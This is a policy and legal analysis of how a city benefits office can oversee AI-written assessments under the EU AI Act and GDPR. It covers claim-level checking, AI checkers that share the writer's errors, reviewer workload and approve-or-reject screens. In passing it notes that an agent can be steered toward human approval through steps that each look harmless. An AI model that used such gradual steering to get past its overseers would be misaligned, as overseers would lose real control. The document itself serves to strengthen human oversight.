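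Telling reviewers what to look for may help more than showing them everything. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), one expert noticed fabricated or incorrect citation details without guidance, and eight did with a structured list of error types. Some of that gain may come from reviewing a second time. A benefits office could give its reviewers a similar list of its system's known faults.

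Together, these studies support showing people the original evidence rather than an AI's verdict. They are weaker evidence about benefits offices, because the texts were short, the participants were not caseworkers, and no applicant's income depended on the result.

### Omissions and misleading true claims

Checking a summary's claims against the transcript cannot reveal omissions, such as the threat missing from the asylum summary. To find omissions, a reviewer has to go through the transcript and check whether each relevant point appears in the summary.

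*PaperTrail* attempts this by splitting the source documents into claims as well. There is some evidence that current models can do such comparisons. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested whether AI models could find errors in summaries of conversations. GPT-5 was good at spotting parts of a conversation that a summary had missed, but all the models struggled with statements whose meaning had changed.

But a complete list of omissions would be almost as long as the transcript, so the software would also have to rank omitted claims by consequence. If it failed to detect the threat in "a place ready for her", it would rank that claim near the bottom. The caseworker therefore still has to read the most important documents herself.

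True claims can also mislead. Suppose a report states that an applicant missed two appointments, did not answer a letter and later said he had "forgotten about it all". Every claim is true and has a source, but the report omits that he was in hospital for the whole month. A reviewer who checked the claims one at a time would find nothing to correct.

In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), reviewers marked misleading, out-of-context information in 19 per cent of short summaries and plainly incorrect information in 7 per cent. However, when experts checked a sample of the marked passages, just over half contained no error, so the true rates are probably lower. The researchers suspect that reviewers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source, which is another reason to show reviewers where the evidence is.

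Reviewers could catch some misleading accounts by asking at the end whether the applicant would recognise the whole report as a fair description of what happened. Asking the applicant directly would be a stronger check.

### Shared errors and unflagged text

A model that checks its own report may repeat the mistakes it made while writing it. If it read "my brother's doctor" as "my doctor" the first time, it may misread the phrase again and mark the false claim as supported. Using a different model to check reduces this risk, but two models can misread the same ambiguous letter. Kamei and colleagues used GPT-5 for both writing and checking. They inserted the errors deliberately, so their test doesn't measure how often a model overlooks its own errors.

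Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that someone must verify an AI checker too, because a person who relies on an unverified one "certifies what has not been reviewed". This argument is right about people who approve an output based on the checker alone. It is less persuasive against using a checker to decide which claims a person examines first, as long as the organisation tests how many errors the checker misses.

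A hypothetical example shows why that test matters. Suppose 100 reports contain 4,000 claims, of which 80 are false. A checker flags 90 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the sound ones. That is 72 false claims and 196 sound ones, or about 2.7 flagged claims per report, which the caseworker can review in four minutes. Eight false claims remain in the unflagged text. But if the checker shares half of the writer's mistakes and flags only 40 false claims, the other 40 remain in text that looks safe.

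The caseworker would see almost no difference between these two checkers, because both flag two or three claims in each report. Research on automation bias suggests that the caseworker might also read the unflagged text less carefully than they would without a checker. To find out how many errors remain, the city should have people check a random sample of unflagged claims. The screen should also label unflagged claims "not flagged" rather than "verified".

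### Whether there is enough time

Naito expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If V × L is greater than C, reviewers must skip some outputs or check them less thoroughly.

A caseworker with six hours a day for reviews can fully review six 40-claim reports, or check the eight decisive claims in each of 30 reports. If the city assigns her 30 reports and tells her to check all 40 claims in each, the work would take 30 hours, five times what she has. The instruction would look stricter than an eight-claim check, but nobody could tell from it which claims she had examined.

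The city can hire more caseworkers, assign each of them fewer reports, limit the number of claims they check, or ask for shorter reports. Cutting a report from 40 claims to 20 halves the review time, but this only helps if the caseworker didn't need the claims that were removed.

Naito's full argument is about institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. AI lets people submit more, so the amount of work can grow by a percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a roughly fixed amount. The work must then eventually exceed the reviewers' capacity. At 30 per cent annual growth, doubling that capacity once would postpone this by only 2.6 years. Naito excludes institutions that have a fixed staff and control their own caseload, because better supervision may keep pace there. The inequality still applies to a benefits office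 as arithmetic, but the prediction of inevitable overload does not.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but evidence from patent offices suggests that time matters. When a promotion reduces the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. Overloaded reviewers may also become more lenient without deciding to lower their standards.

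Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which a person actively questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. Claim-level controls make substantive review easier but do not guarantee it, and an "accept all" button would encourage ceremonial review. Requiring the caseworker to open the evidence for the decisive claims would help somewhat.

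### Counting four outcomes

Lonkar proposes recording four outcomes of human review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output unnecessarily, or escalates a case that the evidence can't settle. A city can count these outcomes claim by claim, so it doesn't have to give a single score to a report in which the caseworker found one error and missed two.

In the invented example, 100 reports contain 80 false claims and 3,920 sound ones. A caseworker who catches 60 per cent of the false claims corrects 48 and accepts 32. If she also changes 1 per cent of the sound claims into false ones, she adds 39 errors, which leaves 71 false claims, only nine fewer than before her review. If that rate were above about 1.2 per cent, her review would make the reports less accurate.

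The third outcome therefore deserves as much attention as the first two. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw three passages caught the most wrong answers but seem to have rejected about 16 per cent of the right ones. Nearly a third of the answers they checked were wrong, so caseworkers who knew that errors were rare might reject far fewer right ones. But a manager who rewarded staff only for finding errors would encourage them to change correct claims.

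The city can count corrections from its log, but it has to search for false claims that the first reviewer accepted. A second reviewer could check a random sample of accepted claims against the file without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The sample must be large enough to detect rare errors. If 0.8 per cent of accepted claims are false, a sample of 100 independent claims will contain no errors about 45 per cent of the time. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. One hundred claims from three reports provide less information than one claim from each of 100 reports, because claims in the same report often share a source.

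Escalated cases need a separate count because they are neither successes nor failures. If one letter gives the applicant's rent as €700 and another as €900, the caseworker can't responsibly accept or correct the claim until someone contacts the landlord. If the city treated every escalation as a delay, it would encourage her to guess, and the guess would appear in the log as an ordinary correction.

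## Whether the law accepts approve-or-reject control

Claim-level review can catch errors that a single verdict lets through, but the law does not always require the better method. Suppose the benefits office trains its caseworkers well, gives them enough time for each ten-page assessment and lets them open every document in the file, but they can only approve or reject the assessment as a whole. Does the city meet its duties as a deployer?

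No court has yet been able to apply Article 26 to such a city, because the high-risk rules do not start until 2 December 2027. The Commission has also not yet published its guidelines on deployers' duties. Those guidelines will not settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state.

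DIN's listing of the draft European standard on human oversight shows separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which suggests that the drafters see these as different functions. If so, a reject button may not be enough for all three. But the clause headings do not mention parts of an output.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, gives more concrete advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). In one example, a system proposes a range for the amount of aid a family should receive. During testing, it proposes a deliberately wrong range, and the official must mark it as wrong and enter the right one. In another example, a doctor must "validate or adjust" each dose that an insulin pump's software proposes. Neither the official nor the doctor could do this with only approve and reject buttons. However, the guide is not binding, and the systems in both examples output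 single values. Correcting such a value replaces the whole output, so the examples do not settle whether an overseer must be able to correct one sentence out of many.

### The case for accepting two buttons

Article 14(4)(d) requires the provider to enable overseers to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". It does not mention parts of an output, so on a narrow reading, a ten-page assessment is one output, just as a risk score is. The Act's definition of an AI system fits this reading, because it lists "content" among the possible outputs, next to predictions, recommendations and decisions, without dividing it further. A caseworker who clicks "reject" disregards the output, and because "or" joins the powers in the list, a provider can argue that one of them is enough.

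The Act also requires only appropriate and proportionate measures. Claim-level software costs money and sometimes misses claims or changes their meaning. A small vendor could reasonably argue that a plain screen and a careful reader are safer than a checking tool it has not tested.

Article 26(3) also helps the city, because it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The city can decide what follows a rejection, for example by having the caseworker write the assessment herself and copy over whatever was accurate. She can always reject the system's text, and a human then has full control of what is written. On this view, having only two buttons makes oversight laborious, but the Act does not guarantee that oversight will be easy.

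Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) take a similar position on software agents in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They describe a control layer that pauses an agent before a risky action, shows a responsible person what the agent has done so far, and waits for that person to approve or reject the action. They consider this precisely the "meaningful human oversight" that the Act envisions, although Article 14 uses the word "effectively". Kaptein and Khan have a commercial interest in this interpretation because they are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing such a control layer.

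But Kaptein and colleagues also warn that sending every action to a human "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". A large group of agents produces more requests than people can properly review. An agent's earlier steps may already have broken a rule before it requests approval, and someone can steer an agent towards approval through a series of steps that each look harmless. They therefore want a policy that determines when to ask a human and what to show them.

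Kaptein and colleagues' argument suits actions better than long texts. A reviewer can answer yes or no when asked whether an agent may email a quarterly report to a client. But if the report contains 40 statements, whether each one is true is a separate question, and a single click approves the sending and all the statements together. Kaptein and colleagues also doubt that a reviewer who faces "a wall of context under time pressure" provides meaningful oversight, and a ten-page assessment can easily become such a wall.

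People can also exercise oversight before the system produces anything. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she reviews each action, she loses the benefit of delegating, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she will notice individual harms too late. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the results and refine the rules. They argue this approach is compatible with Article 14.

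A city could use the same idea to defend its approve and reject buttons as the last step in a larger set of controls. It might forbid the system to describe an applicant's mental health unless a medical letter does so, and require it to refer files with conflicting evidence to a person. These rules would prevent some errors, but they justify a two-button screen less well than similar rules would for an agent that answers dozens of emails an hour. A benefits assessment can wait for a caseworker to correct it, while the agent can't stop for each email.

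### The case against

The wording of Article 14(4)(d) also supports the opposite conclusion. It requires the provider to enable the overseer to decide whether to disregard, override or reverse the output. If the choice belongs to the overseer, a provider that offers only one of these powers has made the choice for her. "Override" would add nothing to "disregard" if both meant refusing the output. In ordinary use, someone who overrides a decision replaces it with another. A caseworker who clicks "reject" removes the false warning of suicidal thoughts, but she can't replace it with the true statement that the applicant was talking about a brother.

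Article 14(4)(a) refers to "detecting and addressing" anomalies. A caseworker who finds the false warning has detected an anomaly, but she can address it only by throwing away nine sound pages. The provider could reply that this clause is about monitoring the system's operation, so it covers recurring faults and not single sentences. The clause also mentions dysfunctions and unexpected performance, which partly supports that reading. But recurring faults in a text generator first appear as single false sentences, and the city could not learn which faults recur from a log of unexplained rejections.

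The duty to let overseers interpret the output correctly is a separate matter. A screen could link every sentence to its source, so that the caseworker understands exactly what is wrong, and still offer only approve and reject buttons, with no practical way to fix the error.

The time lost to rejection matters most in practice. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to check an assessment of 40 claims, 5 minutes to correct a false claim and three hours to write a new assessment after a rejection. Each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. A caseworker who finds every false claim and can correct it needs an average of 34 minutes per file, so she finishes about ten files in a six-hour day. If she must instead reject every assessment that contains a false claim, she needs an average of about 130 minutes per file and finishes fewer than three.

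If the city expects the second caseworker to finish ten files a day, she needs five hours to check them, and the remaining hour is too short to rewrite even one. She can then meet her target only by approving assessments that she knows contain errors, even if the city never tells her to. The screen and the workload together pressure even a caseworker with no automation bias to accept the machine's output.

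Naito adds that Article 14 assumes reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much there is to approve. Fluent text weakens that assumption, because people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. This supports the case against a bare approval, but it doesn't show that a finer control would restore reviewers' ability to scrutinise, and having more options could add to their work.

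The most specific support comes from a checklist that researchers wrote with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into questions for providers of hiring systems. One question is whether overseers can "override or adjust outputs", for example by manually correcting parsing errors or changing rankings, and whether they can do so outside predefined exceptional cases.

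During parsing, the system extracts facts from a CV. Suppose the logistics company's system reads "led a team of 12" as "was part of a team of 12", which lowers the applicant's score and therefore their rank. A recruiter who can correct the extracted fact can have the system recalculate the score, but one who can only reject the result must judge for herself where the applicant belongs among the other 399. Punzi and colleagues also ask at which stages people oversee the system, because a check at the end may come too late to show where an error began.

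They also test the excuse that the deployer can make up for a poor screen, by asking whether an oversight measure that the provider leaves to the deployer is appropriate and feasible. A vendor that tells a city to rewrite every faulty assessment by hand would have to explain how a city with normal staffing could do so.

The checklist has no legal force, and Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested it with users. A provider can answer "no" to a question and justify the answer. Still, the questions show that people who build and check such systems for a bank treat partial correction as something a regulator might expect.

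The case against approve-or-reject control is more persuasive for long texts with many important claims. Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and a control that only works if staff finish three files a day is not effective in an office that must finish ten. But this is mainly an argument against the provider, because the city did not design the screen. The city's duty is to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would be in breach if it kept the target of ten files, since its caseworkers would lack the support to use the only power they have. If it accepted three files a day and paid for the staff this required, it would have a good defence.

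### Accuracy applies to each piece of personal data

The GDPR already applies, so the city can't leave the problem until December 2027. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. As the controller, the city must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for.

This duty does not depend on what counts as one "output". The applicant's rent, savings and health are separate pieces of personal data, even if a single document contains all of them. The false warning breaches the accuracy principle even if the city rightly refuses the benefit for another reason. Once the caseworker knows the warning is false, approving the assessment unchanged would put data that the city knows is wrong into the file.

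Article 16 gives the applicant a right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and to have incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement. The right to completion could help the man whose report accurately recorded two missed appointments but left out that he was in hospital.

The accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps, so an error that survives a careful review is not automatically a breach. Opinions are also harder to correct than facts. In its 2017 *Nowak* judgment, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. It also held that the right to rectification did not let the candidate correct wrong answers after the exam, because accuracy is judged by the purpose of the data. By analogy, an applicant could ask the office to correct "missed two appointments" if the office had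 cancelled both. The applicant could not simply replace "unlikely to cooperate" with a more flattering opinion, but could point out that the opinion was based on a factual error.

The GDPR therefore does not forbid an approve-or-reject control. The caseworker can reject the assessment and write an accurate one, as long as the rejected draft does not stay in the file where a colleague might rely on it. The city does need some way to correct a single fact, inside or outside the AI system. It can't refuse an applicant's request for correction on the grounds that the vendor's software has no edit button.

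The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. Around June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), a column from an association of privacy professionals, reported that the final version could be published by the end of the year. The guidelines could clarify whether a provider that makes correction impractical also fails to meet Article 14.

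### How the Commission defines review of AI-written text

The closest official text on reviewing generated prose is about publishing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which cover this exemption, in July, and their web page now lists them as adopted.

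The European Commission (2026) defines human review as the deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Fact-checking is "a minimum requirement". Editorial control means that a responsible editor has real authority to "approve, alter or reject" the substance. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval without engaging with the content do not count, nor does an editorial policy that is not applied in practice. In one example that does not qualify, a second AI system edits the articles and a person checks only the grammar.

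The exemption no longer applies if the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. The same rule would be useful in a benefits office. If the system rewrites an assessment after the caseworker has approved it, even to improve the style, the file will contain a text she has not reviewed.

The guidelines do not clearly favour either side on whether approve-or-reject control is enough. The definition of editorial control includes the power to alter the text, but the definition of human review sets a standard for the reviewer's work without specifying what controls she must have. A publisher can rely on either definition. One example that qualifies is an AI-written public safety warning that an official approves before its release. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a text could therefore satisfy the exemption if she checked the facts before deciding.

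The exemption does not cover the benefits assessment, because the city does not publish it. The Commission excludes internal documents and private correspondence from the labelling duty. The two rules also have different purposes. Article 50(4) protects readers from mistaking AI-written text for human work, whereas Article 14 aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

A campaigner could argue that if a newspaper must check the facts in an AI summary of a council meeting to avoid labelling it, a city should check the facts at least as carefully in a benefits assessment that determines whether someone can pay the rent. A provider could reply that lawmakers wrote "human review" in Article 50 but chose the broader term "human oversight" in Article 14, when they could have required someone to fact-check every high-risk output.

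The campaigner has the better argument about what it means to review a text. Checking prose is the same work in a newsroom and a benefits office, so a deployer that claims its staff review every assessment should expect a regulator to ask whether they checked the facts. The guidelines are less helpful on which controls are enough. An editor who finds an error can rewrite the article, drop it or publish it with a label. Labelling the assessment wouldn't solve the caseworker's problem, and the applicant can't wait indefinitely for a decision.

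### What a deployer can do about a coarse screen

A city that has already bought the system can have the caseworker compare the important claims with the file and record any corrections before she approves or rejects the assessment. If the instructions for use allow it, she could copy the text into the city's own case software and edit it there. That is safer than attaching a correction sheet, because the next official may read the assessment and overlook the sheet. The city should keep the original draft, clearly marked as uncorrected, with its logs.

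If the software allows it, the city can also configure the system to split the assessment into ten sections of four claims and give each section its own approve and reject buttons. Rejecting a section would then usually discard three sound claims instead of 39. With the same 2 per cent error rate, about 8 per cent of sections (1 − 0.98⁴) would contain an error, so the caseworker would have to rewrite less than one section per assessment on average. She would still need to read the sections together, because a conclusion in section nine may depend on a fact in section two.

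A city that is still negotiating has more options. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests, and the city could include one in which a caseworker must correct a planted false sentence without changing the rest of the text. For the contract's wording, Punzi and colleagues mention the EU's model contractual clauses, which a group specialising in public procurement of AI drafted with the Commission's support. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for contracts between companies in the supply chain, but Punzi and colleagues report that the Office has not yet published any.

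If the vendor refuses, the city can narrow its use of the system. It might use the assessments only for files that depend on a single fact, or use them as a reading aid without storing them. It could also let the system recommend approvals but not refusals, although a false statement in an approved applicant's file could still cause harm later. If none of this is practical, the city should not use the system, because a caseworker's power to ignore it in one case does not help much if the screen is inadequate in half of them.

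Changes to the system itself require more care, because a substantial modification would make the city a provider under Article 25. A paper checklist, a second reader or a copy of the text in ordinary case software doesn't change the system. Using settings that the provider offers should not count as a substantial modification either.

Punzi and colleagues distinguish configuration, such as adjusting a setting within a range the provider has approved, from changes that could be substantial, such as replacing the underlying language model. A city that replaced the model because it produced too many false sentences might therefore take on all the provider's duties under the Act, including responsibility for the screen the city had complained about.

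The city can reduce this risk by asking the vendor to plan for a finer control from the start. The instructions for use must describe any changes that the provider determined in advance when it first assessed the system's compliance. If those changes include a claim-level screen, switching it on should not make the city a provider.

If the city builds a separate AI tool to check the claims, the tool could be an AI system in its own right, with the city as its provider. The city would then have to work out whether the tool helps evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, which is a high-risk use. Ordinary software that displays the assessment next to the source documents avoids that problem.

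### Three outputs under both readings

The two readings lead to different results only for some outputs. In the table, the broad reading treats the whole text as one output that the overseer may simply reject, while the strict reading requires that she can also correct the parts that matter.

| Output | Broad reading: refusing the whole is enough | Strict reading: she must be able to correct parts |
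|---|---|---|
| "Do not interview: no forklift licence" | Complies | Complies, if she can then invite the applicant |
| Ten pages, but the decision depends only on savings | Complies | Complies only if errors in the other claims can't cause harm later |
| Ten pages with many claims that affect the decision | Complies, if she has time to rewrite what she rejects | Fails, unless the deployer provides another way to correct claims |

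For the short recommendation, rejecting the output is nearly the same as correcting it. The recruiter opens the application, finds the licence, rejects the recommendation and invites the applicant. An edit button would add little. She would need to correct the error about the licence separately only if the system stored it and used it again for the next vacancy.

In the second case, suppose applicants with savings above €10,000 get no benefit, and the assessment gives the applicant's savings as €12,500. The caseworker finds €1,250 in the bank statement, rejects the assessment and continues with the claim, so the error doesn't affect the decision. The difficulty arises when the savings figure is right but page seven contains a false health warning. The broad reading lets her approve the assessment because the recommendation is correct, but the strict reading doesn't, unless the city stores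 only the decision and the savings figure. The accuracy principle leads to the same result as the strict reading, because it protects the data in the file as well as the decision.

In the third case, the caseworker must judge whether the applicant can work, based on medical letters, past jobs, missed appointments and care for a child. One false claim may change the weight of several others. She could reach a sound decision by rejecting the assessment and starting again, but only if she has time to rewrite it, so the broad reading has some support. If the city can show that its caseworkers regularly reject faulty assessments and have enough time to replace them, a regulator might accept approve-or-reject control. If they reject almost none, although tests show that half the assessments contain errors, the city will struggle to argue that its overseers can use the reject button in practice.
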